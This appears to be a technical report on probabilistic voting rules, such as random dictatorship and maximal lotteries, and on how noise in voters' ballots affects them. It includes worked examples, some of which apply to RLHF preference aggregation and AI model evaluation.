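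### How one voter becomes a dictator

Pattanaik and Barrett's theorem assumes that the group and all voters obey Luce's axiom and regularity. The aggregation rule must accept every combination of such voters and satisfy binary independence and binary unanimity. If there are at least three options, the group's choice probabilities must then always equal those of one particular voter, on every menu.

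The proof uses two facts about anyone who obeys both axioms. First, if x always beats y, then x does at least as well against z as y does. Regularity implies that y never wins from the menu of all three, so the chances of x and z on that menu add up to 1. Neither chance can be larger than it is on a smaller menu, so P(x over z) + P(z over y) ≥ 1, and therefore P(x over z) ≥ P(y over z). Second, by a similar argument, if y always beats z, then x does at least as well against z as against y.

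The second fact is that if P(x over y) is at least 1/2 and P(y over z) = θ, where 1/2 ≤ θ < 1, then P(x over z) is at least θ. When no choice is certain, this follows from multiplying the odds. The first fact covers the other cases.

The first step is to show that only the probabilities matter. Suppose every voter is at least as likely to choose a over c as a over b. Binary independence lets us assume that everyone chooses b over c for certain, without affecting the other two comparisons. By unanimity the group does the same, so by the first fact it is at least as likely to choose a over c as a over b. Repeating this argument with other options shows that the options' names don't matter, and that the group's probability of choosing an option never falls when the voters' probabilities of choosing it rise.

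**Step 2: one undecided voter can keep society's choice probability at 1/2.** Consider groups of voters with the following power: if all members choose x over y with probability 1/2 and everyone else always chooses y, society chooses x with probability 1/2. The whole electorate has this power by unanimity, so there is a smallest group that has it. Let h be one of its members, and suppose the voters choose as follows.

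| Probability | x over y | z over x | z over y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter h | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rest of the smallest group | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Society | 0.5 | above 0.5 | at least 0.5 |

The first entry for society follows from the group's power. Unanimity requires the next entry to be at least 0.5. It cannot be exactly 0.5, because the group would then have the same power without h and would not be the smallest. The last entry follows from the second fact. Between z and y, h is undecided and all other voters are certain of y. Step 1 therefore implies that whenever h chooses an option with probability 0.5, society chooses it with probability at least 0.5.

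**Step 3** extends this result to probabilities above one half. Take any θ between 1/2 and 1. Suppose h is undecided between x and y and chooses each of them over z with probability θ. Suppose everyone else chooses y over z with probability θ but always rejects x. Society chooses x over y with probability at least 1/2 by Step 2, and y over z with probability θ by unanimity. By the second fact, it chooses x over z with probability at least θ, although only h ever chooses x. If h is certain to choose x, society chooses x with probability at least θ for every θ below 1, so that probability must be 1.

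**Step 4 (θ below 1/2).** Suppose everyone else's preferences are as in Step 3, while h always chooses x over y and chooses each of them over z with probability θ. Society always chooses x over y by Step 3, and chooses y over z with probability θ by unanimity. By the first fact, it chooses x over z with probability at least θ.

Society's probability of choosing each option in a pair is therefore at least h's. Society's two probabilities add up to 1, as do h's, so society's must equal h's. Luce's axiom and regularity then extend the result from pairs to every menu.

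### When no voter is ever certain

Every step depends on voters who choose with probability 0 or 1. Bradley–Terry noise never produces such voters, because its probabilities always lie strictly between 0 and 1. If all voters are like this, there is a rule that satisfies every other condition of the theorem without a dictator. It averages the voters' log-odds, where a voter's log-odds for x over y are

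L(x, y) = ln[P(x over y) / P(y over x)] = ln w(x) − ln w(y).

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a family of rules that includes this one, for annotators who assign a probability to each AI response. Under Plackett–Luce noise, they link this rule to averaging the annotators' reward functions. The following proof that the rule meets Pattanaik and Barrett's conditions is original to this report.

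Suppose the group's weight for each option x, W(x), is the geometric mean of the voters' weights for x. The group's log-odds for x over y are then ln W(x) − ln W(y), which is the average of the voters' log-odds. The group chooses options with probabilities proportional to these positive weights, so it obeys Luce's axiom. It also obeys regularity, because a new option only adds to the denominator of the existing options' probabilities. Binary independence holds because the group's log-odds for a pair depend only on the voters' log-odds for that pair. If every voter chooses x over y with probability at least t, where 0 < t < 1, then every voter's log-odds are at least ln[t/(1 − t)], and so is their average. The group therefore also chooses x over y with probability at least t, which satisfies binary unanimity. All voters have the same influence, so with two or more voters there is no dictator.

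For the voters with weights 9:3:1 and 1:1:1, the group's weights are 3, √3 and 1. The group chooses a over b and b over c with probability 0.634 each, and a over c with probability 0.75. The odds of choosing a over c are the product of the other two odds, as Luce's axiom requires.

Under Bradley–Terry noise, a voter's log-odds of choosing x over y are β(u(x) − u(y)), where β is higher for voters who choose more consistently. A rule that sums these log-odds therefore sums voters' utility differences, each weighted by that voter's β. It avoids Arrow's conclusion because choice probabilities contain information about strength of preference that rankings leave out. If two voters have the same utilities but one has twice the β, that voter counts twice as much, which may or may not be fair.

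*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example in which averaging log-odds favours a different option from averaging win rates. One AI model has a quarter of the influence and prefers response A to response B by 6 units of reward. Two others share the remaining influence and each prefer B by 1 unit. Under the Bradley–Terry curve, the weighted average win rate of A is 45 per cent. The weighted average of the log-odds is 0.25 × 6 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, which gives A a probability of 68 per cent. The results differ because a strong preference can raise log-odds without limit, while a win rate cannot exceed 1.

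Voters who are nearly certain can therefore dominate the result. If one voter chooses a over b with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.001, averaging their probabilities gives 0.30, but averaging their log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.04. A voter who is completely certain has infinite log-odds and overrides everyone who is not. If two voters are certain of opposite answers, the average is undefined.

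When there are more than two options, the rule can also give an option a different probability from the one all voters give it. For example, one voter might choose a, b and c with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The group then chooses a with probability 0.63, although both voters choose it with probability 0.6. Binary unanimity does not prevent this because it applies only to pairs of options.

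Influence can still be shared when some choices are certain if Luce's axiom is stricter. Pattanaik and Barrett, like Luce, apply the multiplication rule only to menus where no pairwise choice is certain. This allows a voter like h in Step 2, who always chooses z over x but is undecided between y and each of them. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) studies a stricter version that also covers menus with certain choices. Under it, a voter must sort the options into ranked tiers and choose at random only within the top tier available, which excludes h.

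The following rule for two tiered voters, also an original construction, meets the other conditions. Anna dictates the group's choice on every pair where she is certain. If only Ben is certain, he decides. If neither is, the group averages their log-odds. The group's choices also form tiers, so they obey the stricter axiom. The rule fails if untiered voters are allowed. If Anna chose like h while Ben always ranked x, y, z, the group would be certain of z over x, x over y and y over z. By regularity, each option would then have zero probability of being chosen from all three.

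Even if all voters are uncertain, a council must know their probabilities to average their log-odds. One recorded ballot from each voter is not enough, because it shows a choice but not how likely that choice was. A council that treated the ballot as a probability would be treating every voter as certain. Under the average rule, however, one answer from each of many voters is enough to estimate the average win rate, and a council can carry out the rule by drawing one voter at random and asking once.

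## What does random dictatorship keep, and what does it lose?

Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and follows it. With two options, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so theorists also call the rule the proportional lottery. In 1977 Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein studied a family of lottery rules that ranges from a coin flip to simple majority. Each rule chooses option A with probability f(s), where s is A's share of the votes. For a coin flip, f(s) is always 1/2. For the proportional lottery, f(s) equals s. For simple majority, f(s) jumps from 0 to 1 as s passes 1/2.

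The average share of voters who get the option they voted for is

s · f(s) + (1 − s)(1 − f(s)) = (1 − s) + (2s − 1) · f(s).

If s is above 1/2, this share grows with f(s), so no rule satisfies more voters than simple majority. Brandt credits this result to Fishburn and Gehrlein. When two out of three voters prefer A, simple majority satisfies 2/3 of the voters, while the proportional lottery satisfies 5/9 on average.

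### Error or preference?

Suppose 101 residents vote between A and B, and each independently records A with probability 0.6. Random dictatorship chooses A 60 per cent of the time, however many people vote. Simple majority chooses A about 98 per cent of the time, which is also how often a majority of 101 independent jurors would reach the right verdict if each were right with probability 0.6.

If every resident really prefers A and 0.6 reflects a high rate of error, majority rule is clearly better. The lottery has a 40 per cent chance of giving the town an option nobody wants. The jury theorem applies here because the residents share one preference, but only if their errors are independent. If one confusing sentence on the ballot paper misled either everybody or nobody, majority rule would also choose A only 60 per cent of the time.

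If 0.6 is the preference itself, the answer depends on whether residents deliberately mix or their moods change. A resident who deliberately mixes would pick A six times in ten if the choice were hers alone. The lottery gives her exactly that mixture, whereas majority rule almost always picks A. If moods change instead, about 60 residents want A on any given day, so majority rule satisfies 60 per cent of residents on average and the lottery 52 per cent.

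Random dictatorship is usually defended as fair to minorities. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, argues that majority rule may be unjust and even undemocratic when it permanently excludes a minority from influence. When a 60:40 vote comes from residents' changing moods, there is no such minority, because each resident gets their way about 60 per cent of the time under majority rule. But in a town where 61 residents always want A and 40 always want B, the average win rate is almost the same, yet majority rule never satisfies the 40. The case for random dictatorship is therefore stronger when a 60:40 vote comes from steady disagreement than when it comes from noise.

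Luck also matters less when a society draws many ballots. *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting* (Amar, 1984) describes a hypothetical legislature in which each district elects its member by drawing one ballot. If two parties split every one of 100 districts 60 to 40, majority voting gives the larger party all 100 seats, while lottery voting gives it about 60.

### Averaging first choices

With more than two options, let pᵢ(x) be the probability that voter i's recorded ballot puts option x first. The council draws each of the n voters with probability 1/n, so

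Pr(x wins) = (1/n) · Σ pᵢ(x).

This is Intriligator's average again. It holds even if the voters' errors are related, because the council reads only one ballot.

In the five-voter election, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Under Mallows noise with q = 0.2, a voter's ballot puts their true first choice at the top 76 per cent of the time, their second choice 19 per cent and their third 5 per cent. Random dictatorship therefore elects a with probability 48 per cent, b with 42 per cent and c with 10 per cent. Without noise, the probabilities are 60, 40 and 0 per cent.

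Every voter's probabilities have the same weight in this average, 1/n, however noisy the voter's ballot is. Saunders describes this as an equal chance of being decisive, which is different from an equal chance of getting one's way. Noise widens the difference, because a voter who often makes mistakes on her ballot will sometimes be decisive for an option she does not want.

That matters if one group makes more errors than another. Suppose 55 per cent of residents prefer the park but record the library one time in five, perhaps because the ballot paper is not in their first language. The other 45 per cent prefer the library and make no errors. The library then gets 56 per cent of the recorded votes. The errors reduce the park's chance of winning from 55 to 44 per cent under random dictatorship, but from almost 100 per cent to almost 0 under simple majority in a large town.

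Since the formula is a sum, one voter's effect on the probabilities does not depend on the other voters. Among 101 voters, a resident who switches from B to A always raises A's chance by 1/101. Under simple majority, the switch matters only if the other 100 ballots are tied. The chance of a tie is 8 per cent if each of those voters records A with probability 0.5, 1 per cent at 0.6, and about 1 in 77,000 at 0.7. For the same reason, if two neighbourhoods merge, the merged electorate's probabilities are the average of the two neighbourhoods' own, weighted by population. Economists call this property linearity.

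### Choices from different menus

Random dictatorship also keeps the group's choices consistent when options join or leave the menu. A set of choice probabilities fits a random-utility model, or is stochastically rationalisable, if it can be produced by drawing a ranking from a fixed lottery and choosing the highest-ranked available option. Each Mallows or Plackett–Luce voter's choices fit such a model. Drawing a voter and then that voter's ranking amounts to drawing a ranking from a single fixed lottery, so the group's choices fit one too. They therefore satisfy regularity, which means that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. This guarantee no longer holds if voters are subject to the decoy effect.

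The version of Borda that picks each option with probability proportional to its score lacks this property. In Sprumont's example, every voter ranks a first, b second and c third. The rule always chooses a when only a and b are available, but it chooses b with probability 1/3 when c is added.

Even when a group's choices fit a random-utility model, the more likely ones can form a cycle instead of a ranking, as the academic's choices of meeting place did. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) illustrates how this can happen even if every voter is perfectly consistent.

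To use random dictatorship, a council needs to know the drawn voter's favourite on each menu. Sprumont asks what a council can do if it knows only the pairwise vote shares, for instance from secret ballots on two options at a time. He requires the council to choose between any two options with probabilities equal to their vote shares, and looks for a rule that extends these choices to larger menus.

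Some such rules fit a random-utility model while treating all options alike. One averages the random dictatorships of all electorates that could have produced the vote shares. But no such rule can also be linear when there are three or more options. Sprumont proves this with the two electorates in the earlier example that split evenly on every pair. A linear rule that follows unanimous voters would have to choose a or c for one electorate and a or b for the other, but the council has the same vote shares in both cases.

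With four or more options, a council faces a further conflict if it wants its choice from a menu to depend only on the vote shares for the options on that menu. Sprumont proves that it then cannot guarantee that adding an option never raises another's probability of being chosen. His proof uses three options, a, b and c, that split the voters evenly on every pair, and a fourth, d. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a to d, but only 10 per cent prefer b to d and 10 per cent prefer c to d. Under that guarantee, when all four options are on the menu, b and c can each have a probability of at most 0.1, and d can have at most 0.4, its share against a. That leaves at least 0.4 for a, and removing d cannot reduce it.

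There could be a second electorate in which b is the option that does well against d, and a third in which c is. The pairwise shares among a, b and c are the same in all three electorates. A rule that ignores d once it is unavailable must therefore give a, b and c a probability of at least 0.4 each, which adds up to 1.2. Random dictatorship avoids this contradiction because it uses first choices, which can differ between the electorates even when the pairwise shares among a, b and c do not.

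Sprumont finds an exception for electorates with a restricted set of rankings. Suppose the options are a small, a medium and a large park, and nobody ranks the medium park last. Anyone who prefers small to medium must rank small first, and anyone who prefers large to medium must rank large first. The pairwise shares therefore determine each park's share of first choices, and the council can use them to carry out random dictatorship. This exception fails when ballots are noisy, because Mallows and Plackett–Luce voters record every possible ranking some of the time. A few ballots will therefore put the medium park last even if no resident's true ranking does.

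### When is honesty still the best policy?

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) shows that every strategyproof rule is a random mixture of schemes in which either only one voter can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. For example, a council could draw two options at random from the whole list and hold a majority vote between them. No voter would gain by lying, but everybody might dislike both options. When there are at least three options, the only strategyproof rules that are also efficient are random mixtures of dictatorships, and the only one of these that treats voters equally is random dictatorship. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) cites a variant that replaces efficiency with the weaker requirement that every option be certain to win on some set of ballots.

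The theorem treats the ballot as exactly what the voter decided to write. Suppose instead that slips can change it afterwards. If a voter intends to submit a ranking r, let p_r(x) be the probability that the recorded ballot puts x first. Her ranking affects her expected utility only through

(1/n) · Σ p_r(x) · u(x),

as long as it does not change other people's errors. Honesty is therefore best, for every set of utilities that fits her true ranking, exactly when it satisfies the following condition. For each k, an honest ranking must make the recorded first choice at least as likely to be one of her top k options as any other ranking would.

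Mallows noise meets this condition whenever q is below one half, because the options a voter lists higher are more likely to end up first. Some lopsided errors violate it, such as when a scanner reads half of all votes for a as votes for c but reads votes for b correctly. A voter with utilities of 1 for a, 0.9 for b and 0 for c then expects 0.5 from an honest vote and 0.9 from a vote for b if the council draws her ballot.

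Noise may also arise before the voter decides, from her mood or how she perceives the options. Random dictatorship is then strategyproof for the preferences she has when she votes, which may differ from those she has the next day. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a form of random dictatorship is strategyproof for training AI systems, but sets aside the problem of estimating people's preferences from noisy answers.

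Voters who are truly indifferent cause a separate problem. Suppose Anna likes a and b equally and Ben prefers a. Option b is inefficient, because a would be better for Ben and no worse for Anna. If the ballot requires a strict ranking, Anna may as well toss a coin, and random dictatorship then chooses b a quarter of the time. Random serial dictatorship fixes this case by letting voters record ties. It puts the voters in a random order, and each in turn narrows the list to her favourites among the options left.

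Random serial dictatorship is an incomplete repair even without noise. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) gives an election with four voters in which random serial dictatorship chooses a and b with probability 5/12 each and c and d with probability 1/12 each. All four voters would be better off with a coin toss between a and b. The paper proves that with at least four voters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to ballots with ties can simultaneously avoid all such inefficiency, be even weakly strategyproof, and treat all voters and all options equally. Noise makes the problem worse because a voter who perceives small random differences between equally good options will seldom record a tie.

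### One good option and a hundred weak ones

So far random dictatorship has lost little that other rules keep, apart from majority's ability to cancel out independent errors. With a long list of options that loss becomes severe. Suppose all voters give option a a utility of 1 and each of 100 other options a utility of 0, and their ballots follow Plackett–Luce noise with β = 3. Since e³ is about 20, a wins any pairwise comparison with probability 20/21, or 95 per cent. But its chance of coming first on a ballot is only

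e³ / (e³ + 100) ≈ 20/120 ≈ 17 per cent.

Thinking of each ballot as a race between the options explains the gap. Option a runs at a rate of 20 and each of the others at a rate of 1. Option a easily beats any single rival, but the 100 rivals have a combined rate of 100, so one of them usually finishes first. Although every voter wants a, random dictatorship chooses another option 83 per cent of the time.

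| Number of weak options | a's win rate against each | a's chance under random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 67% |
| 100 | 95% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 2% |

In a large electorate, Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries would all choose option a almost every time, because a wins every pairwise contest by a wide margin. Even plurality would choose a, since no other option gets more than 1 per cent of first choices. Random dictatorship instead gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of first choices, so it passes on the drawn voter's errors in full. Alipour and Goyal prove that under this kind of noise the rule's worst-case loss of average utility grows with the number of options. Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, find similar growth when voters prefer options closer to them.

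Random dictatorship remains efficient for the recorded ballots, but not for the voters' true preferences. Every voter in the example prefers a to each of the other 100 options. In the five-voter election with Mallows noise, c wins 10 per cent of the time, although all five voters truly prefer b to c.

No reasonable rule can eliminate such failures. Under Mallows or Plackett–Luce noise, there is always some chance that every ballot puts the same bad option first, and a rule that follows unanimous ballots will then choose it. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (2022) similarly concludes that no rule that adds randomness to hide how each person voted can be efficient. But the chance of failure differs greatly between rules. In the 101-option example, the chance of a bad winner under Copeland shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows, while under random dictatorship it stays at 83 per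 cent regardless of the number of voters.

Clone invariance fails in a similar way. If the 100 weak options are near-copies of one another, noise separates them on the recorded ballots, and each copy is another option that a voter might overrate. Adding copies can therefore lower a's chance of winning, which would never happen without noise.

How much harm this does depends on the noise model. Plackett–Luce noise gives every option its own independent error. If the weak options were 100 versions of the same park plan, a voter who overrated one would probably overrate them all, so option a would do much better than 17 per cent. Under Mallows noise, adding weak options does hardly any harm. If voters rank option a first and reverse neighbouring options 5 per cent of the time, it stays at the top of about 95 per cent of ballots however long the list is, because an option at the bottom has to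 pass all the others to reach first place.

If voters behave as Plackett–Luce noise predicts, a council cannot improve random dictatorship by recruiting more voters, but it could try to make the drawn ballot less noisy, for example by drawing the resident first and then giving her time to study the list before she votes. Raising β from 3 to 6 would increase a's chance of winning from 17 to 80 per cent.

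## Does noise change the Condorcet winner or the maximal lottery?

Copeland, Borda and maximal lotteries all work from win rates, so noise can change their results only by changing the recorded win rates. In a large electorate, chance alone changes these very little. With a million voters whose errors are independent, a recorded win rate will usually be within a tenth of a percentage point of its expected value. Noise therefore matters mainly if it shifts the expected win rates away from the underlying ones, which are the shares of voters who truly prefer one option to another, and whether it does so depends on the noise model.

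### Constant flips shrink every margin equally

Under constant-flip noise, let ε be the probability that a voter reverses an answer. If a share w of voters prefer x to y, they contribute w(1 − ε) to the recorded win rate of x, and the other voters contribute (1 − w)ε by mistake. The recorded win rate is

w(1 − ε) + (1 − w)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)w.

A margin is twice the win rate minus 1, so the recorded margin is

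2ε + 2(1 − 2ε)w − 1 = (1 − 2ε)(2w − 1),

which is the underlying margin multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If ε is 0.2, a 60 per cent majority shrinks to 56 per cent, and its margin from 0.2 to 0.12.

When ε is below one half, this factor is positive and the same for every pair, so every majority keeps its direction. The Condorcet winner, any cycles, and Copeland's result therefore stay the same. Borda's order also stays the same, because noise changes every win rate by the same increasing linear function before Borda averages them.

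For maximal lotteries, take any two lotteries p and q. The recorded expected margin of p against q is

Σ p(x) · q(y) · (1 − 2ε) · margin(x, y) = (1 − 2ε) · Σ p(x) · q(y) · margin(x, y).

The left side is nonnegative exactly when the sum on the right is. The noise therefore doesn't change which lotteries are maximal, meaning unbeaten by any other lottery.

This proof works only if ε is the same for every pair. If people find some pairs harder to compare and reverse those answers more often, though still less than half the time, each margin shrinks by its own factor. The Condorcet winner stays the same, but the Borda winner can change. In the five-voter election, Borda chooses b because everyone prefers b to c. In a large electorate with the same proportions, if voters reverse that comparison 40 per cent of the time and make no other errors, b's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and a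 wins with 0.6.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a more general result about Condorcet winners in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*. They replace each win rate t in the two-player game behind maximal lotteries with a function Ψ(t). If there are no ties, the Condorcet winner is always the game's only solution exactly when Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. Ψ does not have to be increasing. Constant-flip noise satisfies this condition because it moves win rates towards one half without taking them across it, but Mallows and Bradley–Terry noise can take them across.

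### Mallows noise can reverse a majority

Under Mallows noise, a voter is less likely to reverse two options the further apart they are in her underlying ranking. *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (2022) gives a formula for the probability that two options k places apart keep their order:

1/(1 − φ^(k+1)) × [1 − (1 − φ) · k · φ^k / (1 − φ^k)].

With φ = 0.5, neighbours keep their order with probability 2/3, and options two places apart with probability 16/21, or 76 per cent.

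Suppose 55 per cent of voters rank a, b, c and 45 per cent rank b, c, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner, with 55 per cent against each rival. After the noise, its win rate over b is

0.55 × 2/3 + 0.45 × 5/21 ≈ 0.474.

| Comparison | Underlying win rate | Recorded win rate |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 47.4% |
| a over c | 55% | 56.9% |
| b over c | 100% | 66.7% |

Option b now beats both other options, so it is the Condorcet winner on the recorded ballots. Copeland and maximal lotteries both switch from a to b.

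The majority, who prefer option a to option b, rank b immediately below a, so they often swap the two. The minority, who prefer b to a, rank c between them, so they swap a and b less often. The table also shows that no function Ψ can describe this noise, because a starts with 55 per cent against both rivals, but its win rate falls against one and rises against the other.

Option c causes the reversal without coming close to winning. Without c, a and b would be adjacent in every voter's ranking, and a would keep a recorded majority of 51.7 per cent. Whether a council thinks c should matter depends on why the minority ranks it in the middle. This ranking could mean that these voters strongly prefer b to a, but they might see little difference between any of the three.

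A much lower error rate for neighbours than one in three, which is high, would have the same effect. In this example, b overtakes a once φ exceeds 4 − √15, or about 0.127, where voters swap neighbours 11 per cent of the time. With φ = 0.5, b would overtake a even if a had a 61 per cent majority.

In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) describe a system with errors of about this size. Working with a non-profit that distributes donated food, they modelled each stakeholder's preferences so that the models could vote on where each donation should go. Each person has their own true ranking, and the noise comes from the model's mistakes. The models predicted about 90 per cent of pairwise choices correctly. If that were the accuracy for neighbours, a would narrowly keep its majority in the 55:45 example, with 50.4 per cent. But if it were the accuracy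 for options two places apart, predictions for neighbours would be less accurate and b would win. Kahng and colleagues warn against assuming 90 per cent for neighbours, because the model would then almost never put options 30 places apart in the wrong order.

### What happens to Borda

Borda chooses b both before and after the noise in the 55:45 example. The underlying average win rates are 0.725 for b, 0.55 for a and 0.225 for c. The recorded averages are 0.596 for b, 0.521 for a and 0.382 for c.

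With three options, Mallows noise never changes Borda's order. A voter's true second choice beats her third choice as often as it loses to her first, so its average win rate on her noisy ballots stays at 1/2. When φ is 0.5, the average win rate of her first choice falls from 1 to 5/7, and that of her third choice rises from 0 to 2/7. Each option's distance from 1/2 therefore shrinks to 3/7 of its original size, both for every voter and in the average across the electorate. Other values of φ change only this factor.

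With four options, the shrinkage is slightly uneven. Suppose 50.5 per cent of voters rank a, b, c, d and 49.5 per cent rank c, b, a, d. Borda chooses a, with an average win rate of 0.670 against 0.667 for b. After Mallows noise with φ = 0.5, it chooses b by 0.587 to 0.586. The noise changes Borda's choice here, but a remains the Condorcet winner. Such cases require a near tie, however. Kahng and colleagues prove that Borda rarely misorders two options whose true scores are moderately far apart, and that no such guarantee holds for a wide family of majority-based rules.

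### Bradley–Terry noise counts strength of preference

Under Bradley–Terry noise, the size of a majority matters less if its members care little. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a to b by 0.1 units of utility, and 40 per cent prefer b by 0.8. With a steadiness β of 5, the voters who prefer a record that preference only 62 per cent of the time, while those who prefer b do so 98 per cent of the time. Option a's win rate is

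0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.018 ≈ 0.381.

Noise has turned a 60 per cent majority for a into a 62 per cent majority for b. If the majority had preferred a by 0.8 and the minority had preferred b by 0.1, noise would have increased the majority for a from 60 to 74 per cent. In the first case, a keeps its majority only if β is above about 16. At that value, voters with the weak preference make mistakes only one time in six.

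Option b gives voters 0.26 more utility on average, so the reversal is good for a council that wants to maximise average utility but bad for one committed to majority rule.

Noisy comparisons also do not reliably favour the option with the higher average utility. Suppose 45 per cent of voters prefer a by 0.8 and 55 per cent prefer b by 0.5. Option a is better on average by 0.085, but b still wins 52 per cent of recorded comparisons. A voter with a gap of 0.5 already answers correctly 92 per cent of the time, and a gap of 0.8 adds only six percentage points because the logistic curve is nearly flat in this range.

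### Recomputing a maximal lottery

When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1 and the sizes of the margins make no difference. In a cycle they do. Suppose a beats b by a margin of 0.2, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.6. A lottery that uses all three options must have an expected margin of zero against each of them. Against a and b this means

−0.2 · p(b) + 0.6 · p(c) = 0 and 0.2 · p(a) − 0.4 · p(c) = 0.

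So p(b) is three times p(c) and p(a) is twice p(c), which gives probabilities of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. In any three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Option b gets the most because it is the only option that beats c, which has the largest winning margin.

Margins this large could not come from a single set of complete rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the three margins can add up to at most 1, and these add up to 1.2. They could arise if different groups of people compared different pairs. Halving all three margins makes them compatible with complete rankings and, by the scaling proof, leaves the lottery unchanged.

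Uneven shrinkage does change the lottery. If noise halves only c's margin over a, from 0.6 to 0.3, the probabilities become 4/9 for a, 3/9 for b and 2/9 for c. Option a is now the most likely winner, although no majority has reversed.

Now keep c's margin over a at 0.6 and let a's margin over b shrink towards zero.

| Margin of a over b | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
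| 0.1 | 0.364 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 0.002 | 0.399 | 0.599 | 0.002 |
| −0.002 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the positive margin shrinks towards zero, the probabilities approach 0.4, 0.6 and 0. Once the margin turns negative, b beats both others and wins with certainty. A change of 0.2 percentage points in one win rate therefore removes a's 40 per cent chance of winning. At a margin of exactly zero, every lottery between these two extremes is maximal, so b can have any probability from 0.6 to 1. Such ties are rare. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that the margins that allow several maximal lotteries are a negligible part of all possible margins.

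Mallows noise can push an election over such an edge. In Brandt's cyclic example, 40 per cent of voters rank a, b, c, 40 per cent rank b, c, a, and 20 per cent rank c, a, b. Without noise, the maximal lottery chooses a with probability 3/5. With φ = 0.5, the share of recorded ballots ranking a above b falls from 60 to 49.5 per cent, and a moves narrowly ahead of c. Option b then beats both rivals, so the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty.

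Other jumps are small. Brandl and Brandt give an example in which 100 delegates choose between four budget proposals or a mixture of them. The maximal lottery, read as a mixture, gives 17 per cent of the weight to A, 17 per cent to B, 67 per cent to C and none to D. In a large body with the same rankings, Mallows noise that swaps neighbouring proposals 9 per cent of the time changes these weights to about 7, 10, 83 and 0 per cent. At a swap rate of 17 per cent, C beats every other proposal and gets all the weight. Most of the change is gradual, and the final jump moves only a few per cent of the weight to C.

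### How serious is the discontinuity?

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, treat sensitivity of this kind as a serious weakness. In their example, English and Spanish speakers compare three AI models. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3, but model 1 beats model 3 among English speakers and loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every margin is 0.6. The maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5 per cent each if English speakers are 49 per cent of the total, but selects model 1 with certainty if they are 51 per cent.

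Noise that affects one group more than the other has the same effect as changing the groups' sizes. Suppose English speakers are 55 per cent of the total, so model 1 should win. If they reverse one answer in five and Spanish speakers make no errors, the English speakers' margins shrink from 0.6 to 0.36. Model 3 then beats model 1 in the pooled data, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 about 46 per cent each and model 2 about 7 per cent.

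Simple majority is just as discontinuous, since a tiny change can turn certainty for one option into certainty for another. Near such a discontinuity, the wrong lottery is almost as good as the right one when judged by expected margin. If noise changes no margin by more than δ, the expected margin of a fixed lottery p against any lottery q also changes by at most δ. A lottery that was maximal before the noise therefore loses to any other by at most δ after it, and a lottery that is maximal after the noise loses by at most δ under the original margins. This may not reassure voters who care a great deal about the option that the lottery drops.

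Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing the lottery with the best worst-case expected margin over a range of plausible margins. In the cycle where b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.6, suppose a's margin over b could be anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Choosing b with certainty could then lose to a by 0.1. The robust lottery chooses b with probability 10/11 and c with probability 1/11. Because c beats a, this mix limits the worst-case expected loss to 0.036.

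On votes from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from AI models, the ordinary maximal lottery put all the probability on a single model. The robust version divided it among four and did better for the language group it served worst. It also reduced the gap in win rates between the votes used to compute the lottery and held-out votes from roughly 6 percentage points to 2. However, robust lotteries violate population consistency.

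A different remedy is to ignore the sizes of the margins. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker (2018), in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, study versions that transform every margin before computing the lottery. One version counts every majority as 1 and gives each option in a three-way cycle a probability of 1/3. Noise that shrinks margins unevenly cannot affect this version unless it reverses a majority. But a reversal can cause a larger jump, from 1/3 each to certainty for one option. This version can also choose a lottery when another would be at least as good for every voter and better for some, under any utilities consistent with their rankings. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker prove that only the version with untransformed margins always avoids this.

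### Why maximal lotteries are the only rule of their kind

The case for maximal lotteries rests mainly on the characterisation by Brandl and colleagues, whose main theorem uses population consistency and composition consistency, a stronger form of clone invariance. Suppose b and b′ are next to each other on every ballot. Composition consistency requires the rule to give the two together the probability that b would get without b′, and to split it between them in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

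Random dictatorship is clone-invariant but fails the stronger condition of composition consistency. Suppose half the voters rank a, b′, b and half rank b, b′, a. Random dictatorship gives a and b probability 1/2 each. If only b and b′ were available, it would give them 1/2 each, so composition consistency would require b and b′ to get 1/4 each when a is included.

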